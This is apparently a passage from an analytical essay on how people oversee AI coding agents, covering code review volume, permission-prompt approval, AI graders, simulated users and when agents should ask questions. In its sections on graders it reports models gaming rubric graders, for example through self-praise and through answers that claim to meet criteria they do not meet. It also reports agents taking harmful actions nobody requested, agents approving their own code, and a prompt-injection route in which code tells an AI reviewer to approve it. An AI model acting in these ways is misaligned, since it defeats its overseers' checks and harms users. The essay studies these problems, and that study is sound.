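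Her feedback ceiling seems to have risen from three decisions an hour to 60, but she considers few of the 60 carefully. The number of errors she misses also grows faster than the number of versions. Suppose one version in ten contains a wrong refund, and she finds 90% of these errors in a 20-minute test but only 10% in a one-minute glance. If she tests three versions a day, she misses about one error a month. If she glances at 60 a day, she misses more than five errors a day, which is 180 times as many errors from 20 times as many versions. A log of her approvals would show the increase in accepted work but not the missed errors.

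### Reviews that leave a record

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for traces of review on 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular GitHub projects:

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
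| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People therefore left a trace on about 16% of these pull requests. Of the 12,975 with any recorded review, 31% had a mixed one. (The paper's text prints 40.34%, but its own counts give 31%.)

A change with no recorded review may still have been read. The person in charge of a project can read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count such cases as unreviewed because they could not tell them from changes nobody had read. The developer who started the agent may also have read the code before submitting it. The study also counts comments such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review, though anyone can type that without reading the code.

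The 61% also depends heavily on which projects are counted. The researchers could compare 9,616 of the agents' pull requests with ones that people wrote in the same projects. Of these, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, against 35% of the people's. Human reviewers took part about equally often (30.1% and 30.8%), so people were not avoiding agents' work in these projects. Among the other 23,980 agent pull requests, 74% had no recorded review.

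Reviewers did write less about agent pull requests. The study's counts work out at 0.43 human review comments per agent pull request and 0.74 per human one. Part of this gap arises because reviewers often told the agent to do something, such as fix a fault, and the study counts those comments separately. A reviewer may have to read the code closely before giving such an instruction. With those comments included, the figures are 0.60 and 0.75. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and differences in either could explain the remaining gap.

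Their data are a snapshot, so they cannot show whether review weakened as the number of pull requests grew. The company with the doubling target provides better evidence, because people reviewed a smaller share of its pull requests as the total rose. But its records show only whether someone reviewed a change, so a one-minute review counts the same as a 20-minute one.

### Reviewers say they have become stricter

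Reviewers, however, say they are more cautious with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written code less, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving it.

They also said they required different evidence for AI-written changes. For a person's change, 41% most often approved once tests covered the risky behaviour, compared with 24% for an AI's. For an AI's change, 55% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 29% for a person's. If time ran out with part of the change still uncertain, 44% would typically block an AI's change and 19% a person's.

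If reviewers really do this, their check has become stricter. But reasoning through critical cases is slow, and 78% of respondents to the same survey had seen an increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*).

Many respondents try to return some of the work to whoever submitted the change. Before starting a review of AI-written changes, two-thirds wanted the changes to pass their tests, 57% wanted a clear description, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. 65% of respondents were more likely to postpone or skip a review if the description was vague or generic. These conditions at least keep the bottleneck visible, because a change that doesn't meet them has to wait. However, an agent can write passing tests and a fluent description within minutes, so evidence that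 a known person will maintain the code may be the most useful of the three.

The two papers use the same respondents, so they do not independently confirm each other. Some invitations went to people known to have posted review comments, who may be more conscientious than those who approve without commenting. A more important problem is that the answers are self-reported. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This gives some reason to doubt that reviewers are as strict with AI's work as they say, particularly when the changes are hard to follow.

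### Permitting a command and accepting a product

Coding agents may also stop to ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. These decisions are much easier to count than careful readings of code, but each one only determines whether the agent may take a particular action. The shop's programmer could carefully consider every request, such as whether the agent may delete a folder of test orders, and still release a form that pays the wrong refund.

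Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code later would not make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

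Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company says a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex.

A rising approval rate alone is weak evidence that people are checking less carefully. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who rejects only the dangerous commands approves 99.9%, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that people became less attentive, or that the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

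The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to build, so users can compare it with what they want. A command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. Some reports involved both.

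Many people have stopped answering permission prompts at all. In Anthropic's August data, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In those sessions the setting approves actions by default, so even a perfect record of the user's clicks would leave out most of what the agent did.

### When it makes sense to look less closely

Checking less can be reasonable when an agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose it takes 30 seconds to check a command, and one command in 1,000 causes damage that takes an hour to undo. Checking all 1,000 would take more than eight hours and save at most one hour. But if the damage is the permanent loss of the shop's order history, checking every command is worth the time.

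It therefore matters whether mistakes can be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible, though Anthropic's own model classified the actions. If that is roughly right, people could sensibly let most actions through and save their attention for the few that need it. The developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed seem to want something similar. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, they called for agents whose actions were limited, visible or reversible in more than half of their responses.

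Anthropic's February analysis also supports a favourable reading of how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions gave Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

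The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. They may still be watching, since an attentive user has no reason to interrupt work that is going well. The increase in interruptions is also weak evidence of vigilance. A user who has switched off the approval prompts can no longer refuse a command, so some interruptions replace refusals. Others have little to do with supervision. Users made 17% of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and another 14% because they had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves.

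Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. If people were matching their attention to the risk, we would expect them to look harder at some kinds of work than at others, so this looks more like personal habit, although some of the developers may have had better agents or safer projects. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. One of its explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A product owner with limited time for review faces the same problem.

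### Planting an error

Someone who trusts an agent for good reason and someone who has stopped reading will approve the same harmless commands. To tell them apart, researchers can plant an error and see whether the person catches it.

Anthropic had a research vendor run a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

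Most of these testers were clearly not checking well enough to stop a dangerous command. It is less certain that their attention declined as the number of prompts grew. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with a decline, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Developers working on their own projects have more to lose than the testers did, so they might catch more, but they may also have answered thousands of prompts, which could make them less attentive.

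Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was defending its decision to let an automated check approve most actions by default. It conceded in an earlier article that this is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. The results from the planted commands suggest that such people are uncommon, at least among paid testers.

Auditing sessions afterwards is another way to test the quality of approvals. Anthropic used an AI model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually, the agent had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Such actions could include deleting rows from a live database. Manual approval therefore doesn't always prevent serious harm, but the flagged sessions were not a random sample, so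 the 6.3% is not an estimate of how often approval fails in ordinary use.

These tests concern permission, and the closest equivalent for code review is planting errors in code. The experiment with 385 developers did something similar with its incorrect revisions, but it varied the complexity of the code, not the number of changes each person had to judge. To test whether volume has an effect, a company could give reviewers the same planted errors on randomly chosen quiet and busy days.

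The shop could test acceptance by giving the owner a version of the form that pays a refund she has already ruled out. It would need to do this many times to learn much. Even if she caught all ten planted errors, she could still be missing up to about a quarter of such errors, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten proper tests would also take more than three hours of her time.

Planted errors also work only when somebody already knows the right answer. They could not have revealed that the owner was overlooking the third mug before anyone had thought of it. To find an oversight like that, the shop would have to pick a few accepted versions at random and have her test each one again for the full 20 minutes, including cases she chose herself. If she reversed a larger share of her approvals from busy days than from quiet days, she would know that she had been keeping up by looking less closely.

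## What happens when an AI stands in for the customer or reviewer?

The owner of the mug shop has an hour a day to test refund forms, but a model could test them around the clock. Many software teams already use AI for some of their checking. Duma and colleagues found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests in popular GitHub projects.

An AI stand-in is a model used in place of a human customer, product owner or reviewer. Some stand-ins review code and comment on its faults. Others grade finished work against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Still others play the user or product owner, answering an agent's questions or trying the product and rating it. All of them have plenty of time, but they differ in the other things a customer has to supply:

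| Stand-in | Knowledge | Authority | Close look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | The code and its tests | Usually only comments, unless the team lets it approve changes | Can read every line |
| Grader | Whatever the criteria mention | Decides which version survives, if nobody checks its scores | Checks each criterion but may ignore everything else |
| Simulated user | Whatever its instructions contain | None, unless the owner delegates some | Tries the cases it thinks of |

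None of them can determine what the owner wants to refund on the third mug unless somebody has written it down. She could let a model or her assistant decide, but she would still have to live with the result.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Suppose a product owner would reverse 5% of the answers given on their behalf. A human assistant who answers 20 questions a day would make one mistake a day, while a model that answers 2,000 would make 100, and fast agents may build on those mistakes before anyone notices.

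Speed also does less obvious harm. When approval takes almost no time or effort, an agent can make many versions of the same form and keep the one with the highest score. That version is likely to be good, but the grader is also likely to have overrated it.

Let a version's approval score be its true value plus an error. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and are independent of each other:

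$$A = V + E, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid A] = \tfrac{1}{2}A$$

The second formula holds because value and error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of any score. The standard deviation of the scores is √2. The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 = 2.18, and the value of the version with that score averages half of this, or 1.09.

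| Attempts | Approval of the winner | True value of the winner | True value if the grader made no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Going from ten attempts to 100 improves the chosen form, so the extra attempts may be worthwhile, but it also increases the overstatement from 1.09 to 1.77. If the shop needs a form worth at least 2, the best of 100 seems more than good enough with a score of 3.55, but its true value averages only about 1.8.

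### Errors that an agent can exploit

In this example the errors happen by chance. The outcome is worse if the agent can produce them on purpose. Suppose an agent divides ten units of effort between improving the form and making its report more reassuring. Each unit put into the form adds 1 to both the form's true value and its approval score. Each unit put into the report adds 2 to the approval score and nothing to the value. As the agent shifts all its effort from the form to the report, approval rises from 10 to 20 while the value falls from 10 to 0.

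Approval can rise while true quality falls only if the grader's error depends on something the agent can change. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias cannot cause this, because it shifts every score by the same amount. A grader that gives every form two points too many, for example, still ranks them correctly.

Researchers have studied this effect mainly in training. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a model to produce more of whatever scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained against a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an output, and used a second, "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), they found that optimising against the first model beyond a certain point lowered the score from the second.

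More recent experiments show the same pattern with graders that use rubrics. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known flaws in the grader by giving a bonus to answers that contained certain words, followed a certain format, included a blessing or praised themselves. They tested each flaw on two sets of tasks and tracked the score with and without the bonus.

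In six of the eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off. When the flaw was a preference for self-praise, training on health questions lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the flaw raised it to 47.4. With each of the other two flaws that the model learned to exploit on health questions, it ended slightly better than it started.

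Wang and colleagues suspect that the two exceptions occurred because the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover the bonus. In the other settings, exploitation began between step 68 and step 478 of training. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers. For example, if good refund forms usually come with detailed reports, an agent might soon learn to write detailed reports regardless of the form's quality.

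A planted flaw shows how the effect works but not how often ordinary graders have such flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used ordinary graders. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, using scores from either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the grades. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted how many of the grader's newly credited criteria all three panel members rejected.

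With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The problem did not show in the weak grader's own scores, which were still at or near their peak when training ended. Common mistakes included crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or one that covered the right topic without making the required point.

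A grader can give credit to an answer that only claims to succeed. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the trained model's answers increasingly stated that they satisfied the rubric, even when the required derivation was missing. When a model that had to quote supporting text regraded the answers, the mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

A stronger grader does not fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

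The criteria help explain this, because about 90% of the rubric's weight went to whether answers contained something and less than 9% to whether they were correct or avoided something. A list of what to include is easier to write than a list of everything that could go wrong. The shop owner might ask for a form that checks the order number, explains the refund and gives a contact address, but she could add "does not refund $8 on the third mug" only if she had thought of that case.

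The panel consisted of models, and people might value long, complete answers differently. The researchers also trained only once in each setting. But the same models judged with and without the rubric, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

### Revising until somebody approves

A coding agent that revises one form usually does not go through hundreds of training steps, so it has less opportunity to learn its grader's weaknesses. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested a case closer to ordinary revision. A model reviewed 984 research papers and edited them in response to its own reviews, for ten rounds.

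When the instructions allowed only superficial edits, 36% of the papers scored higher and 22% scored lower. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower. The edits therefore had a real but small effect. Allowing the model to fabricate evidence did not raise scores any further, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the changes made the papers inconsistent. No human reviewers read the edited papers, so we can't tell how many of the higher-scoring papers were actually better.

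The unedited papers also show that an agent doesn't need to edit a form to get a good score if it can keep resubmitting it. In the earlier example, the highest of ten independent scores of one unchanged form would average 1.54 above the form's true value. All of that increase would be error, because the form would be no better.

The same effect can occur with a human proxy who approves repeated revisions. An agent that keeps revising the form until the shop assistant likes it will tend to stop at a version she overrates. The owner can also overrate a version if she hasn't tried returning a mug. But a person who properly tests three versions a day needs more than a month to test 100, and she may notice that the latest one is an old form with a new report. A model can score 100 versions in minutes and may not remember the earlier ones.

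### How well do model graders agree with experts?

Model graders can agree closely with experts when the criteria are clear. In *iRULER* (2026), two experts and a model scored the same work against a rubric. The model's total scores agreed with the experts' at 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the structured rubric, agreement was 0.76. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another.

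Models have done worse at broad judgements of quality. Hatzel and colleagues measured how far models' scores were from the average score that human reviewers gave each paper. The best combination of model and instructions was off by 0.65 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper 2.5. The models' scores correlated with human scores about as well as human reviewers' scores correlated with each other, but the reviewers agreed only weakly.

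An AI reviewer's score can depend more on the choice of model than on the work. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), three models scored papers under identical instructions. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), which covers assessments of research in British universities, concludes that models' scores are not good enough to replace experts' scores but might help identify articles that need another human opinion.

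Close agreement on ordinary work does not guarantee that a grader will stay accurate when an agent optimises against it. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training began, but by the end of training the panel rejected 65% of what the grader had newly credited. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers all criteria and the second only new credits. Still, a team that had tested the grader only at the start would have had little reason to expect so many rejections.

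### Errors that the agent and its grader share

Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. In the selection example, averaging the scores of two graders with independent errors raises the true value of the attempt selected from 100 from 1.77 to 2.05. If the second grader makes the same errors as the first, the value stays at 1.77.

Mahmoud and colleagues found reason to expect some overlap in graders' errors. Their weak grader wrongly credited about seven times as many answers as the stronger one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They may still have erred on different answers, so a second grader might catch some of the first one's errors.

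A model that checks an agent's work may share the agent's errors. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), every reviewing model gave higher average scores to papers written by models than to those written by people. The models' papers may have been better, but the same result would appear if the reviewing and writing models favored the same style.

The overlap is probably greatest when a model checks its own work. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations on 300 GitHub projects. In 928 of these, an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and 94% of the time the same agent had written it. An agent that decided $8 was a sensible refund may well decide the same when it reviews the form. Making 100 versions won't help if they all pay $8.

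### AI code reviewers

Zhong and colleagues also found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. The adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones. Developers may find it easier to ignore a tool than a colleague, so the gap in adoption probably exaggerates the gap in quality. The data end in November 2025, and newer AI reviewers may do better.

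The subject of the comments matters more for acceptance. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. Human reviewers also asked what a change was for and why the author had designed it that way. A question like that could bring the $8 refund to the owner's attention, but a comment about rounding to the nearest cent would not.

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at what happened to pull requests after review. Their dataset contains 3,109 pull requests, but the main comparison covers only those on which reviewers commented without formally approving the change or asking for revisions:

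| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |

The paper concludes that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace human ones. The difference of 23 percentage points is too large to be chance, but selection may account for part of it. The people in charge of a project are more likely to comment on a change they want. If they ignore a change and only an automatic reviewer comments, the change falls into the AI-only group and may go unmerged because nobody wanted it rather than because the AI reviewed it badly.

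Some of the AI reviewers were security scanners. One of them had commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that were closed without merging. A scanner that comments only when it suspects a vulnerability will mostly comment on flawed changes. In those cases, the review may have worked as intended by preventing a merge.

The selection of pull requests also affects the comparison. The sample left out pull requests that people had approved or sent back for revision. AI reviewers never formally approved or rejected anything, so all the pull requests that only they reviewed stayed in. We can't tell from the published figures whether this exclusion raised or lowered the merge rate for human review.

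Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that noisy comments led developers to abandon changes. In 60% of the 98 closed cases, no more than about 30% of the AI comments raised a substantial problem, as judged by keywords and manual checks. But the researchers did not make the same count for merged changes, which may have attracted equally noisy comments. They acknowledge that correlation does not imply causation. A fairer test would randomly assign similar pull requests to AI or human reviewers and later count the faults each missed.

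### Simulated users are easier to please

When developers test an agent, they often use a model to answer its questions. In the *SWE-Clar* experiment, for example, a model with the complete requirements played the client. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people. Both groups brought the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same customer-service agent.

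The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated users were more polite, gave more information at the start and complained less when things went wrong. For instance, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A real customer might write only that he wants to return something, and the agent then has to find out what and why.

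Models also rated the conversations more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much higher on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it had completed the task. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. In a small trial, telling models to behave more like the people in the study made some behaviours more realistic but lowered the overall match.

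Automatic checks were no better a substitute for the users' judgement. Among conversations that failed the benchmark's own check, users considered 71% successful, and among those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is expected, because a user may not notice a wrong database entry. But the check also missed results that users cared about.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of user simulator alone could change an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. The researchers also had people in four countries try 18 shopping tasks on which the agent averaged a 50% success rate with simulated users. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 45% of the time, so simulation overstated its success only modestly overall.

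The errors on individual groups of tasks were larger. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with those participants. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20 percentage points, compared with 12 for speakers of Standard American English. A shop that tested its form only on simulated buyers could miss problems that affect some real buyers.

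Both studies probably overstate how well simulated users would stand in for the owner. The people in them played customers from written instructions, so somebody had already decided what each customer wanted. The owner of the mug shop has no such instructions for the third mug. She may work out what she wants only when she sees the form pay $8, and a model playing her would have to invent that reaction.

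### The case for ending human code review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that teams should stop requiring people to review routine code changes. He presents no new data and relies on earlier studies and the economics of review. He writes that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and that agents can now do everything reviews are for: find defects, enforce standards, pass on knowledge and keep the team informed.

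He considers having people review agent-written code a dead end. Reviewers can't keep up, so they approve whatever looks plausible and passes its tests, and the review delays the team while giving it a false sense of safety. He would have independent agents review each change and call in a person when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

His criticism of human review fits much of the evidence on volume and attention. An AI reviewer doesn't have to be as good as a careful person to improve on someone who approves everything at a glance. For a routine change, such as a software library update, the shop may well be better off with a model that reads every line.

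The evidence that agents are good enough is weaker. Monperrus cites their success on more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in existing programs. But SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests, and somebody had to decide what the program should do before those tests could be written. He also calls agents' reviews deterministic, but in *Review Arcade*, three identical runs of a model gave different scores to about 40% of the papers. Reviews of code may be more stable.

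Monperrus admits that an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the code. He suggests using several reviewers based on different models and training them to say when they don't know. He also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in the code telling the reviewer to approve it, and he knows of no complete defence.

His argument doesn't cover acceptance in general, and he doesn't claim it does. The cases he reserves for people include "changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given access to". The $8 refund is one of them, and more AI reviewers would not reveal whether the owner wants it.

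If she wrote down her policy, a model could check the next offer against it, perhaps more reliably than her assistant. The argument therefore covers the part of acceptance that consists of applying decisions she has already made.

But Monperrus expects developers to spend more time stating requirements precisely enough for agents to act on. That brings back the full specification, which iterative supervision was meant to replace. A model might predict from the owner's past decisions that she would refund nothing on the third mug, but like the assistant's guess, that would be a prediction of a decision she had not yet made.

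## How should scarce human feedback be spent?

An agent that reaches a question its instructions don't cover can guess, ask a proxy or wait for the customer. Each option takes some time and may produce a wrong answer, so a sensible rule is to choose the one with the lowest expected loss from delay and errors.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the mug shop $L$ minutes of work, or the equivalent in money. The agent guesses wrong 40% of the time. The assistant takes ten minutes to answer and is wrong 20% of the time. The owner also takes ten minutes, but the agent first waits an hour for her, as it would if 12 agents shared her attention. Even her answers turn out wrong 5% of the time, because she misreads a question or changes her mind. The expected costs in minutes are

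$$\text{guess} = 0.4L, \qquad \text{assistant} = 10 + 0.2L, \qquad \text{owner} = 70 + 0.05L$$

Guessing is cheapest when $L$ is below 50, asking the assistant from 50 to 400, and waiting for the owner above 400.

| Question | Cost of a wrong answer | Guess | Ask the assistant | Wait for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a button | 10 min | 4 | 12 | 70.5 |
| Which reasons for a return to list | 200 min | 80 | 50 | 80 |
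| Refund on the third mug | 1,000 min | 400 | 210 | 120 |

These error rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the assistant were wrong more than 35% of the time, asking it would never be the option that loses the least time, whatever the value of $L$. The thresholds also depend on how busy the owner is. With three agents instead of 12, the average wait falls to about four minutes and her answer takes up 14 minutes. The agent should then ask her whenever a mistake would waste more than 40 minutes, and it never has a reason to ask the assistant.

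The rule gives a minute of the owner's time the same weight as a minute of the agent's. When she has more questions than she can answer, the ten minutes she spends on one are taken from another. If each of her minutes is weighted as five of the agent's, her answer counts as 60 + 5 × 10 = 110 minutes, and the threshold for waiting for her rises from 400 to 667.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents make a similar comparison, weighing the expected benefit of an answer against the effort of giving it. This method did at least as well as the researchers' best hand-tuned rules in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Those tasks are much more limited than building software, where an agent may not know which answers are possible or how much harm a mistake would do.

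### Cheap rework and unnoticed mistakes

Since an agent can rewrite the refund calculation in minutes, $L$ may seem small for almost every question. But rework is cheap only if someone notices that it is needed. Suppose correcting the refund takes ten minutes if somebody notices the mistake at once, and the shop loses the equivalent of 1,000 minutes if nobody does. If the chance of noticing is $d$, then

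$$L = 10d + 1000(1-d)$$

With a 90% chance of noticing, $L$ is 109 minutes, so the agent should ask the assistant. Making the repair ten times faster reduces $L$ only to 101 minutes. Raising the chance of noticing to 96% reduces it to just under 50 minutes, and the agent should guess instead.

The shop would therefore gain more from an agent that lists its assumptions where the owner will read them than from one that repairs mistakes faster. But a list of 40 assumptions might not help, because she would have to find the one about refunds among 39 about fonts and file names.

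### Can agents tell which questions matter?

To apply the rule, an agent has to notice that it faces a question and estimate how serious a mistake would be. Recent experiments suggest that agents often fail to notice. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave models programming tasks with missing information and found that they struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured both how often agents ask and whether they ask about the right things. They took 300 tasks in programming and database queries and put three to five gaps in each, by removing necessary information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. Agents could question a simulated human, who supplied the missing information if a question addressed one of the gaps. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. These are the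 results for programming:

| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions that addressed a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The agents missed most of the gaps, and many of their questions were about something else. They did better on database queries, where Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps and passed 39% of the tasks.

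The pass rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because an agent passed a task only if it resolved every gap. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four only 1.5% of the time if the chances were independent. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing. The benchmark therefore shows that agents miss questions they need to ask, but it does not measure how often such questions come up in ordinary work.

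The problem may be partly due to training. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and resolving gaps, it asked better questions and passed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also bases its training on which information most affects success, and considers which questions a user can answer.

Newer models still stop asking questions early. In the *SWE-Clar* experiment, Li and colleagues let nine models ask a simulated client an unlimited number of questions. In typical conversations, the client had fully explained, on average, 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, when the agent stopped asking. The agent could work out some of the rest from its files, so it was missing less information than these figures suggest. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed every test on 67 of the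 100 jobs.

Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the models described it wrongly 2.8% to 6.4% of the time and incompletely another 2.4% to 14.9%. So some of the work based on the shop owner's answers would be wrong even if she never made a mistake.

### Questions whose answers change the work

A question can sound important without being worth the customer's time. The owner cares what she pays for mugs, but her supplier's price doesn't affect how the refund form should work. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell which questions are worth asking. They used 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a human or simulated operator knew facts missing from the agent's records. A solver could calculate the best plan with and without each fact, so the researchers could put a value on every question.

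They defined a fact's regret as

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\text{without the fact}),\ \ell(x;\text{with the fact})\}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the loss from plan $x$ compared with the best possible plan. The formula gives the worst-case loss of the safest plan an agent could choose without knowing whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

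In one task, an agent planned rides for two vehicles. An early return time for one vehicle changed the best plan, but a similar rule for the other did not. A limit on the length of rides made no difference by itself, yet ignoring it could make the plan 14% worse once the other hidden facts were known. An agent may therefore be unable to rank all its questions before it has some of the answers.

Four leading models were only slightly better at uncovering facts that changed the plan (39% to 52%) than similar facts that didn't (32% to 41%). Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

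Asking was harder in the experiment than it might be at the shop, because the operator answered only questions about specific objects. An agent could not ask whether there were any other restrictions. The owner could answer that question, although she might not think to mention the third mug.

Tang and colleagues also had people play the operator on 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. Even so, allowing up to two revisions reduced the share of impossible plans from 33% to 8%. Telling an agent that its plan is wrong can help even without an explanation, so a quick rejection is worth the customer's time when they can recognise a bad plan at a glance. A customer checking this quickly would not catch the $8 refund, because the form looks finished.

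### When should an agent ask?

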